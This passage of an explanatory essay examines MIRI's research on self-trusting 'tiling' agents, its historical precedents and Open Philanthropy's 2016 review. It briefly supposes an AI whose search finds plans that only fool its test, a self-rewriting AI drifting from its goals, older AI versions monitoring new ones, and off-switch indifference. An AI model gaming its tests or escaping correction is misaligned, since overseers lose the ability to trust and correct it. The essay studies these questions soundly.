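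Moving from proof to probability removed the impossibility. A probabilistic reasoner can endorse the later conclusions of a reasoner just like itself without a descending series of weaker theories. Probability is a reasonable framework, and arguably a more natural one than proof for an agent in an uncertain world, so critics who blamed logic were right that this part of the obstacle was an artefact of the formalism. Critics who blamed unlimited computing power had a weaker case, because Critch's theorem holds without it.

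Some difficulties came back in another form. MIRI had turned to proofs partly to avoid assuming that agents know every consequence of their beliefs, but the 2025 theorems make that assumption again so that agents can calculate expected utilities. The agent with the two buttons faces no logical barrier to reasoning about its other self, but it may expect that self to choose badly, and it then goes along with that choice. This problem may partly be an artefact of UDT 1.0, since choosing a whole policy at once fixes it. But the agent must then plan for every situation in advance, which no realistic agent could do.

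The problem of trust without prediction is still unsolved for agents that have to act. Reflective oracles rely on prediction, and UDT 1.1 leaves nothing to decide later. The most realistic theorem for UDT 1.0 requires the agent to know the value of a choice it hasn't made. Logical induction comes closest, but it covers only beliefs and gives an agent no way to tell when its trust has become justified.

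A difficulty that turns up in several kinds of mathematics is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. That is decent evidence for MIRI's view that the puzzle about proofs reflected a real gap in understanding. But the frameworks are not independent, because mostly the same small group of people built them, and they were nearly always looking for a guarantee that an ideal reasoner could rely on. People trust colleagues, doctors and their own future selves without such a guarantee, and they sometimes get it wrong. If AI systems can manage with that kind of trust, some of the remaining difficulty may come from asking for a theorem.

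## Evidence from comparable research: other problems first solved with unlimited computing power

Soares also defended MIRI's method in its 2015 post, writing that people are bad at predicting technology decades ahead but have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations that far in advance. His examples included chess, computation and probability.

These examples are all successes, which limits what they can show. Soares listed no failures and did not estimate how often such work succeeds. Examples are also easy to find, because a solution that works with limited computing power normally works with unlimited computing power too. A case supports MIRI's method only if somebody found the idealised solution first and it then helped people build the practical one.

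### Chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe, who knew something about stage magic, correctly argued that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess at all. He accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do arithmetic, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. But he argued that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and that the opponent's free choices would interrupt any fixed series of movements.

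Shannon's exhaustive search of 1950 answers this objection. The machine doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose, because it prepares for all of them. Poe was intelligent and had noticed that chess is hard because the possibilities multiply, but he was wrong on a question of principle that the idealised solution later settled. Yudkowsky thought the most obvious reason Shannon found the answer more easily than Poe was that Turing and Church had worked on the nature of computation in between.

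Shannon's perfect player was still far from a usable program. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions. For a game of 80 half-moves, that number has 124 digits.

Alpha-beta pruning, a later invention, reduces the work. Suppose the program is playing White and has found a move that keeps the game level. It looks at a second move and sees that one of Black's replies wins White's queen for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, without examining Black's other 34 replies, because the move is already worse than the first. If the program always happens to look at the best moves first, then for even *d* it has to examine only this many positions:

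$$2\cdot 35^{d/2}-1$$

| Half-moves ahead | Full search | Alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

A chess program that examines a million positions a second needs 26 days to search eight half-moves ahead without pruning, and at best three seconds with it. Pruning saves no time if the program examines the worst moves first, so the program also needs a good way to guess which moves to examine first.

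The pruned search finds a move exactly as good as a full search to the same depth would. Programmers could prove this because the idealised solution had defined the full search. Shannon's own shortcut, stopping early and counting the pieces, had no such guarantee. People had to learn by experiment which ways of scoring an unfinished game worked, and this took up much of the 47 years before Deep Blue's victory.

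Chess supports Soares's argument well, but it doesn't quite match what MIRI was doing. Shannon described the perfect player and the practical one in the same paper, so nobody spent years on the idealised problem first. Go, which Soares did not mention, can also be solved with unlimited computing power, but knowing how helped much less. Nobody found a good hand-written rule for scoring unfinished games. Programs reached the level of the best professionals only in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

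### Computation

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each gave an exact definition of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. Turing's version was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other, given a description of that machine. He also showed that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever stop. Working electronic computers that stored their own programs followed about twelve years later. Soares saw Turing and Church's work as a success for his approach, because they had solved problems in principle that they could not yet solve with machines.

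Critics of MIRI have replied that in computing, engineering came before theory. Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer nearly a century earlier, and companies had been selling special-purpose calculating machines for decades. They argue that finding the theory behind devices that already work is far easier than creating a field without any such devices.

The objection is partly right. Experience with adding machines would never have shown that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. But Turing had a working example, since he modelled his machine on people computing with pencil and paper, which they did every day. Tiling researchers have no comparable example of an agent that has rewritten itself many times and kept its goals.

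People also drew wrong conclusions about AI from the theory of computation, as Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo describes in *paradigms for computation*. Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. The physicist Roger Penrose and others concluded that computers could never do what human mathematicians do. The theorem is correct, but computers have become good at mathematics. Wyeth considers several explanations for the mistake, including that logicians had not studied learning, or algorithms that sometimes fail. A program that learns from huge amounts of messy data and makes mistakes is very different from a machine that starts with fixed axioms and must never be wrong.

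A commenter went further and said that what a machine could do without constraints "basically didn't matter at all", because we need to explain how people manage with limited resources. Wyeth thought this was only partly true, since it did not account for Penrose's mistake. The commenter answered that Gödel's theorem had never ruled out automating the parts of mathematics that people care about.

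This is an awkward precedent for tiling. Löb's theorem comes from the same branch of logic, and the original obstacle to tiling also concerned machines that accept only what they can prove. As with Penrose's argument, the theorem is true but applies to fewer reasoners than it first seemed to.

### Probability

Soares thought the history of probability was a particularly good analogy for MIRI's work. For hundreds of years, people who tried to make their intuitions about chance precise ended up with contradictions. In a well-known puzzle from 1889, the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Three reasonable methods give one half, one third and one quarter.

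In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms. They require you to first specify the possible outcomes and how probability is spread over them. Each method of drawing the chord then has its own correct answer, which shows that the original question was incomplete. MIRI hoped for this kind of clarification. When people disagree about whether an agent can trust its successor, they may be using different ideas of trust without realising it.

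Kolmogorov's probability theory is also an idealisation, though he did not assume a fast computer. It leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics, so the statement that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1, even if nobody has worked it out. AI researchers use the theory all the time without trying to build a perfect reasoner. Soares thought people could have got quite far with neural networks without the theory, but would have lacked important tools. For instance, it makes it easy to see that a program can never learn something it initially gives a probability of zero.

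The order of events supports him less well. Insurers, gamblers and scientists had been calculating probabilities for well over two centuries when Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. The axioms gave an existing subject a rigorous foundation, so the example is a better argument for foundations in general than for working on them before anyone has a practical method.

### Expert systems

Pearl's graphical models are a more recent case. Soares claimed that they had replaced the improvised rules of expert systems, but Cannell disputed this. A graphical model is a diagram of which things directly influence which others. Suppose a medical program deals with 30 symptoms and diseases, each either present or absent. A table of the probability of every combination would need more than a billion numbers. If each item depends directly on at most three others, a graphical model needs at most 240 numbers,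 eight for each item, because three influences can combine in eight ways.

With unlimited computing power, nobody would need the diagram, since a computer could use the whole table. Pearl's advance was valuable because real computers are limited, but it also depended on probability theory, which had already specified the correct calculation. The case therefore gives some support to both sides, because researchers knew from the theory what to aim for but made progress by thinking about how to avoid most of the work.

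Soares described the history as a series of steps in which people approximated first logic, with complicated rules, and later probabilistic reasoning. He expected more such steps. Cannell added fighter jets and game-playing programs to his list of areas where hand-written rules had remained in use. He thought neural networks were the first method to replace such rules almost everywhere. Neural networks are more complicated than the systems they replace, but the complexity comes from training, so people have to write much simpler code.

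Another participant thought Cannell had overstated this, because logical methods still dominated areas such as formal verification and operations research, even though neural networks had taken over vision and translation. Soares needed only to show that a principled method can replace many special cases, and medical diagnosis is an example. But if Cannell was right about the other fields, something other than a principled method usually replaced the special cases there.

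### AIXI as a precedent

AIXI is the closest precedent for tiling, because it is also a theory of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky (2015) called it the "perfect rolling sphere" of the subject. It is as unrealistic as the frictionless balls in physics exercises, but he thought people had to be able to picture the simple case to understand the complicated ones.

AIXI gave people a common reference point. According to Soares, DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, on a theory closely related to AIXI, among four signs that the time was ripe to work on general AI. This is evidence that the theory influenced people's confidence, but weaker evidence that it influenced design, since Soares also said that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI.

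*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presented the first practical agent based on AIXI. AIXI considers every possible future, but this agent sampled some of them at random and concentrated on the promising ones. It also replaced AIXI's set of all computer programs with simple models that predict the next observation from recent ones. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) tested an agent of this kind on a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The agent learned to find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill made them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

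The Pac-Man agent came about nine years after Hutter defined AIXI. Chess took 47 years, but beating Kasparov was a much greater achievement than playing Pac-Man. The agent's designers used the theory to identify what to approximate, namely planning and prediction, and for both they adapted existing algorithms that had not been invented for AIXI.

There is little sign that the wider field found AIXI useful. Cannell reported in 2015 that AIXI papers had about 100 citations and that a search of the main online forum for machine learning found only one mention of it. These measures are rough, but they are consistent with what Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project has claimed, that complete axiomatic theories have not helped real AI systems.

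AIXI's status as an ideal is also in some doubt. It prefers hypotheses that are short when written as programs, and their length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for many purposes, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it matters a great deal for AIXI. In an unlucky language, the shortest hypothesis might be that any departure from some pointless routine ends all future reward. AIXI would then stick to the routine and never find out that the hypothesis is false. Leike and Hutter concluded that their results undermine every existing sense in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. Chess doesn't have this problem, because its rules define what counts as winning.

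### Putting AIXI inside the world

Researchers had often said that AIXI would fail as a model of an agent inside the world because it is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people usually assumed without proof that the most obvious repair would fail too. This repair, which they called joint AIXI, treats the agent's actions and perceptions as a single stream of data from the same world, so it looks for programs that explain both.

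Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each turn and its reward is the number it chose. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action, a pattern anyone would see after a few turns. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it needs to predict only the rewards. Joint AIXI has to predict the actions as well, so an irregular series of actions can shift its belief away from the hypotheses that predict rewards correctly.

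A small correction to Joint AIXI's probabilities fixes much of this. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. The correction rescales them to add up to 1, so 60 per cent for a 1 and 20 per cent for a 0 become 75 and 25 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this correction, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate in any environment that follows computable rules without chance, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubted that the result would extend to environments that involve chance, but left the question open.

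The failure also requires an adversary to pick the actions. An agent that chose for itself might never produce such a sequence of actions, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave badly in ordinary circumstances. The failure looks at least partly like an artefact of the formalism, since it disappears in environments without chance once the probabilities add up properly. The result shows how hard it can be to tell a deep flaw in an idealised agent from a technical one, even after years of discussion, though it doesn't show that AIXI would understand the danger of dropping an anvil on its own head.

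Wyeth and Hutter thought that MIRI's reflective oracles solved these problems neatly, and they called the version of AIXI that uses them excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Plain AIXI is more complicated than any environment it can model, while reflective AIXI is on the same level as its environments and can learn about its own actions. Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate, because there is a procedure that gets closer to the right choices the longer it runs. This is a better result than anyone has shown for plain AIXI.

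They saw a serious limitation in reflective AIXI. It still has unlimited computing power, so it is not clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. This is the main question for tiling, since an agent with unlimited computing power has little reason to build a better successor.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, extends this work to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, and so it cooperates. The preference for short programs encourages this kind of reasoning, because a world that runs the same program twice has a shorter description than a world that runs two unrelated programs.

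Meulemans and colleagues relied on reflective oracles for their most general agents, and they suggested that the theory fits current AI agents, whose underlying models also predict both actions and observations. So an idea from MIRI's unbounded research reached researchers at a large company after ten years, but as part of another theory. That theory is mainly about how agents predict one another, not about whether an agent should approve a smarter successor.

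### QACI

Later alignment researchers have disagreed about whether to keep putting off the problem of limited computing power. In 2023 Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, an alignment research group, explained a plan called QACI in a dialogue. The plan is to write a mathematical formula that scores every action an AI could take, and then build an AI that looks for a high-scoring action. Nobody could evaluate the formula, because it involves computing whole universes from their beginnings to find the one we live in and the people whose judgement should count.

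Leake thinks the AI doesn't need to evaluate it, because the AI can make reasonable guesses. One character asks whether another, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Calculating this from the start of the universe would take an absurd amount of computing power, but anyone who knows Shinji can give a sensible answer. An AI smarter than people should be able to do at least as well.

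This follows the pattern of Shannon's chess player, with an exact ideal first and approximations afterwards. The formula avoids the mistake of using a symbol for something that nobody knows how to compute even in principle. But while Shannon also described the approximations, the plan includes very little about the AI that would do the guessing. Leake's characters decline to discuss how to build it, partly because they think publishing a method would be disastrous.

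QACI also handles tiling in a way that MIRI's selection rules were meant to prevent. The first AI would produce a single output, such as a computer command, and then stop. Leake expects that command to build and launch a better AI. The first AI would have to ensure that the second kept its goals and could safely improve itself, so the plan relies on a machine to solve a problem that Soares thought people had to solve first.

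### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, also starts from AIXI but treats limited computing power as part of the problem. An early example was her framework for logical uncertainty, which MIRI announced in 2016. It starts with a reasoner that has limited resources and is therefore uncertain about the answer to any problem too hard for it to solve exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists limits on computing resources first among AIXI's key problems.

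Her main reason is that the limits change what an agent can believe. A real agent has to work with many hypotheses about the world, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents just as complicated, so the true description of the world cannot be among its hypotheses. As Kosoy put it in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Most theories of ideal reasoning assume that the true description is among the agent's hypotheses, and someone who starts with AIXI's unlimited resources can easily overlook how much those theories depend on this assumption.

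Reflective oracles remove AIXI's version of this difficulty, but Kosoy pointed out that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if every agent uses the same one. In effect, somebody has to coordinate the design of all the agents in advance, which is a strange assumption for agents that meet as strangers or rivals.

Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. A hypothesis is then a set Φ of possible environments μ, and the agent looks for the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

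$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility, and 𝔼 is its average value when policy π meets environment μ. The bakery's delivery program, for example, cannot simulate every driver in the city. It might have only a range of times for each route, 20 to 60 minutes for the motorway and 30 to 40 for the back road. If its utility depends only on arriving early, it takes the back road, because the worst case is 40 minutes rather than 60. Kosoy said in the interview that this approach basically solves the decision puzzles that MIRI had written about, including Omega's coin game. If she is right, a method designed for agents that cannot model everything also handles puzzles that MIRI had usually studied with idealised agents.

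But Kosoy also uses idealisation. In 2018 she proposed working out first what an agent could learn from its data, then whether it could learn this with a reasonable amount of computation if it had only a few hypotheses, and finally whether it could do so with a realistic number. Some of the problems she studies would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent faces two indistinguishable buttons, one leading to permanent happiness and the other to permanent misery. More computation would not help it choose, and it cannot learn by trial and error because either result is permanent. A bad self-modification could be a trap of this kind.

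She also agrees with MIRI that experiments need a theory, because without one it is hard to know whether their results will hold for larger systems or different designs. She compares proofs about alignment with proofs in cryptography, which don't guarantee that a system is secure but give people a definite set of assumptions to check. Her disagreement with MIRI's method is therefore fairly narrow. She is willing to ignore for a while exactly how much computing power a calculation needs, but not the fact that an agent is smaller than its world.

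Her programme has not yet shown that this works better. She wrote in 2023 that it had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work remained and might not be finished in time. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which lists new publications, the programme still had more problems ready to work on than researchers.

### Vision and language

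In 2015 Soares counted computer vision and language among the problems that people knew how to solve by brute force but not in practice. Trained neural networks now perform well on both, which fits his view that deep learning is a tool for such problems.

It fits his account of chess less well. The engineers who trained these networks did not start from AIXI and look for shortcuts, and there is no equivalent of the proof that alpha-beta pruning leaves the answer unchanged. Wyeth knew of no convincing explanation in learning theory for why neural networks do so well on new data. As in chess, an unbounded solution existed before the practical one, but there is little evidence that it helped anyone find or understand the practical one.

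The success also provides little direct evidence about Soares's second class of problems, which nobody could solve even by brute force. A network learns to label pictures because people can score its answers, but nobody can score a program's decision to trust its successor in the same way, since the consequences may take years to appear and may be irreversible.

Language models make part of the second class look easier than it did. One difficulty with the diamond-making computer was finding carbon in an unlabelled model of the world. A language model can recognise a description of diamond in terms of atoms, or of protons and electrons, though no programmer told it how the two descriptions are related. This partly confirms Sotala's expectation that experimental machine learning would deal with this sort of question.

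Besides recognising diamond in a description, the computer would have to keep aiming at real diamond even when its search for better ways to make it turned up plans that only fooled its test. If it wrote a replacement for itself, it would need some reason to think that the replacement would aim to make diamond too.

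## Evidence from expert review: how outside researchers judged the approach

Past research can't settle whether work on tiling will prove useful, so people have also asked experts. The most thorough attempt came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run jointly by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much to give MIRI. Its staff found the work hard to judge because it often fell outside any academic field, so they organised a detailed review of five recent pieces of MIRI's research.

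### Who reviewed what

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" was the closest of the five to tiling, because it concerns how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty: the papers "Optimal Predictors", "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", and the result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

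Four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy acted as internal reviewers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed logical induction after hearing a presentation. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

| Work | Internal reviews | External reviews | Published reviews |
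|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimal Predictors | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inductive Coherence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Other accounts give different totals. Soares counted twelve reviewers by including the four advisers and the eight outsiders but not Dewey. Open Philanthropy reported seven reviews from the eight outsiders and did not explain the difference. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, because it covers only the finished papers and one adviser had not given permission to publish. Soares also counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. He thought neither was compelling alone, and that the interesting discovery was how badly their methods fitted together. His list of five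 included a paper on reflective oracles, which Open Philanthropy did not review.

The review had two limits. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on the older papers, so nobody reviewed the original tiling draft. It also asked the outside reviewers mainly about novelty, difficulty and what the results add to the theory of reasoning, and the opinions about AI safety come almost entirely from the advisers.

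### A proof checker that reasons about itself

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal system that several programs use to check mathematical proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes software that proves statements of the form "if a copy of HOL defined inside HOL proves φ, then φ". Kumar and others had already shown that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it, meaning every consistent way of interpreting its symbols. The software builds a model in which φ means the same inside as outside, so a proof of φ in the inner copy establishes φ in the outer system.

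Because of Löb's theorem, the outer system needs an assumption that the inner one lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations of set theory. A system that assumes ten of these, nested inside one another, can trust a system that assumes nine. By itself, this produces another chain of systems, each trusting the next, that eventually ends.

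They kept the tower from running out with a relative of the trick with the unknown number K. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace any part of itself, including the part that approves replacements. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it allows, behave safely for *t* updates. Let C(*t*) mean that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs *v* only with a proof that C(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that such a proof can be relied on, at the price of one more cardinal:

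$$\Box\,\forall t\,\bigl(C(t)\to\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\bigr)\;\to\;\forall t\,\bigl(C(t+1)\to\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\bigr)$$

To show that the original system is safe for ten updates, *v* only needs to be safe for nine, because installing it uses up one. The formula guarantees this if there are ten nested cardinals, so the extra cardinal and the used-up update cancel out. Each new version can repeat the argument because the proof it needed covers every *t*. Someone outside the system still has to believe that there are as many nested cardinals as updates, but set theorists often work with stronger assumptions.

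MIRI wanted a working implementation because theory alone might have misled its researchers about where the engineering difficulties lay. They ran into some difficulties that the theory had not made obvious. The worst came from HOL's ability to apply one definition to many types of data.

The external reviewer called the paper an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, no one had previously built a general-purpose system that could support towers of any height. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet verified an actual self-replacing program or built a proof checker that runs inside HOL. The reviewer recommended a concrete case study, since the method might fail at scale in ways nobody could predict.

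Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. He added that MIRI aimed to check that the idea worked in code and to encourage program verification specialists to make tools that could handle systems that change.

### Whether a realistic AI would meet the obstacle

Both internal reviewers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One thought it would probably not affect an AI that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This reviewer had considered the question in detail and did not consider it settled, because mathematical proof is powerful and nobody knew what future reasoners would look like.

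Soares agreed with most of this and said that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He wanted to turn that intuition into a theory, and cited logical induction as recent progress. He also corrected the adviser's impression that MIRI expected good reasoning to resemble logic. He said MIRI used logic only because it was the tool available for handling claims like "this program outputs 7".

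The other adviser expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use rules of thumb and turn to logic only when it helps. Soares answered that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. This is a good reason to find out which kinds of self-reference fail, but it assumes that the heuristics approximate proof-based trust, which the adviser doubted. Someone who trusts a colleague after years of working together is not approximating a proof that the colleague is always right. If probabilistic reasoners avoid the obstacle, as Soares thought likely, a heuristic could also be approximating something that does work.

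This adviser also saw easier solutions for an AI that did rely on proofs. It could start with enough levels of trust for any number of rewrites it would realistically make, or improve its components separately while each kept some simple property. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. Finite towers of trust levels help "in a sense", he wrote, but nobody at MIRI had a proof-based agent that they wanted to run and that lacked only a large enough number of levels. He still saw the obstacle as a symptom of the best available models of abstract reasoning being unable to handle self-reference.

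The adviser's suggestion is sound engineering advice, because a million levels would last any real machine a long time. It does not answer Soares, who wanted an explanation, but his defence makes the value of the work depend on whether the symptom has an interesting cause. He admitted that choosing which puzzles to pursue takes mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on.

The advisers rated the paper less harshly than their doubts suggest. The adviser who expected probabilistic reasoners to escape the problem rated the paper "fairly typical" of AI safety research. This adviser found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other work, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions held. The adviser who suggested finite towers thought the paper less promising than typical AI safety research. This adviser reasoned that if AI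 turned out to work by proving theorems, it would probably take much longer to arrive, so the problem was not urgent.

### Guarantees that arrive too late

The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" deal more directly with unlimited computing power. The paper gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and guarantees certain good properties as it runs for longer and longer. An external reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. If stage *n* took 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for example, stage 10 would take more than 10<sup>308</sup>. The reviewer also suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early estimate was to the final one, which would make the estimates of little use to anyone who has to decide soon.

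Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. It started from uncomputable ideals, such as AIXI's prediction method, and worked towards computable methods. He therefore took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly that the method was computable, which he considered progress.

An internal reviewer objected that the guarantee had little to do with safety. The reviewer argued that an AI that never notices some pattern in mathematics can be perfectly safe if it knows that it is uncertain. But an AI with the guarantee could be certain of something false today, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The reviewer preferred research such as the work on double Q-learning. Programs that use ordinary Q-learning learn the value of actions through trial and error, and they tend to overestimate that value. Researchers noticed the bias, designed a version that corrects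 it, and found that the new version also worked better with neural networks.

Soares thought this was a good kind of research, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He favoured problems that few others were working on, which is a defence only if those problems also matter. The adviser had listed three circumstances in which this one might matter: AI very unlike the systems of the time, progress too sudden to study the real systems first, or computing power so plentiful that behaviour in the limit was what counted.

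In a blunter comment, an external reviewer who had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", then told readers to take this with a huge grain of salt. Soares answered that MIRI deliberately picked questions that did not suit the field's established methods, hoping some were only awkward and not very hard.

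### Christiano's case for leaving the problem to machines

One of the internal reviewers of the HOL paper endorsed an argument from Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Christiano imagines an AI that shares our values, reasons as well as people do, and is deciding whether to build a successor. The AI can estimate the expected value of a world containing that successor as it would any other quantity, and as well as a person would, without needing a special justification for trusting the successor. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem of stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to such an AI.

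He also answered the worry that a long series of rewrites demands almost perfect reliability. In 2013 Fallenstein had imagined a billion changes. Christiano pointed out that ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient:

$$1.3^{10}\approx 13.8$$

By then the AI would have become so much better at design that the earlier work would hardly matter. He therefore expected tens of important changes, with small ones bundled together. If there are ten changes instead of a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing damage, the chance of no damage is still 99 per cent. Ordinary testing might be enough to keep the risk from each change that low.

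Bugs that crash a program are easy to notice. The dangerous ones change what the program aims for but leave it otherwise working almost exactly as intended. Christiano thought these were much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and that older versions of an AI could also monitor new ones. He also doubted that an AI given the wrong standards of reasoning would pass them on forever, since a good predictor would adopt any pattern of reasoning that led to correct predictions.

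Christiano compared self-trust to trusting wise colleagues, whose opinions are evidence that new information can outweigh. Suppose an AI discovers that it assigns a probability of 49 per cent to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability of less than 50 per cent". It can see that the sentence is true, and it is free to revise its earlier belief, so it changes its mind.

Christiano's argument is weakest in its starting assumption that the AI already shares our values and judges its own designs about as accurately as people would. The argument therefore shows that a trustworthy AI could handle self-improvement. Soares's reason for working on tiling was that people may have to trust an AI before they know it meets these conditions. Christiano would have to reply that getting the first AI right is a separate and more urgent problem. That position is reasonable, and it makes tiling a lower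 priority but still a real problem.

He had helped develop the probabilistic system that describes its own probabilities, and Open Philanthropy considered him the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work.

### The verdict and the grants

After a day-long meeting with the advisers, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It held the second conclusion only tentatively, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable. Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work to be roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The general impression was that the work was neither trivial nor impressive, though the HOL paper was the clearest exception.

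The advisers agreed most strongly that the research would be especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy said it could have argued for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. It gave the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Another reason was MIRI's early work explaining why AI systems might not share human values. Open Philanthropy also hoped the money would bring more technical people into the field and that MIRI's new machine learning research would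 turn out better. It remained worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning.

MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and described the reviews as "generally negative". Soares considered most of the criticisms reasonable.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very highly of it. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of the balance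 of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

The grants are poor evidence about tiling-agents research. Open Philanthropy made the first largely for reasons other than the research it had reviewed, and the review behind the second was about logical induction, not agents that act only on proofs.

### How much weight the reviews can bear

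Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. He gave the HOL paper a 10 per cent chance of a good external review, 65 per cent of a "meh" and 25 per cent of a bad one. He expected similar indifference to most of the other papers, whether or not they contained real progress, because explaining why MIRI cared about the problems would take more conversation than the reviewers had time for.

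If he was right, a lukewarm review is only weak evidence about whether the work is valuable. Suppose 60 per cent of valuable work and 80 per cent of worthless work gets a lukewarm review. After seeing such a review, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate that the work is valuable from 50 to about 43 per cent.

But the HOL paper got the good review he had considered least likely. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the "Asymptotic Convergence" result was incorrect, but an external reviewer found gaps in its proofs serious enough that readers could not rely on the results as written. MIRI later published clarifications. So outsiders could recognise difficult work and spot careless work without sharing MIRI's reasons for doing it, but they were much less able to judge whether the work would matter.

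In the email that Soares printed, Yudkowsky wrote that progress at this stage mainly means greater conceptual clarity, and he thought technical difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether anyone uses its off switch. The proposal failed completely, but anyone who had studied the failure knew there was an unsolved problem and would not overlook it. Yudkowsky also expected the simple core of a useful solution to look obvious to reviewers.

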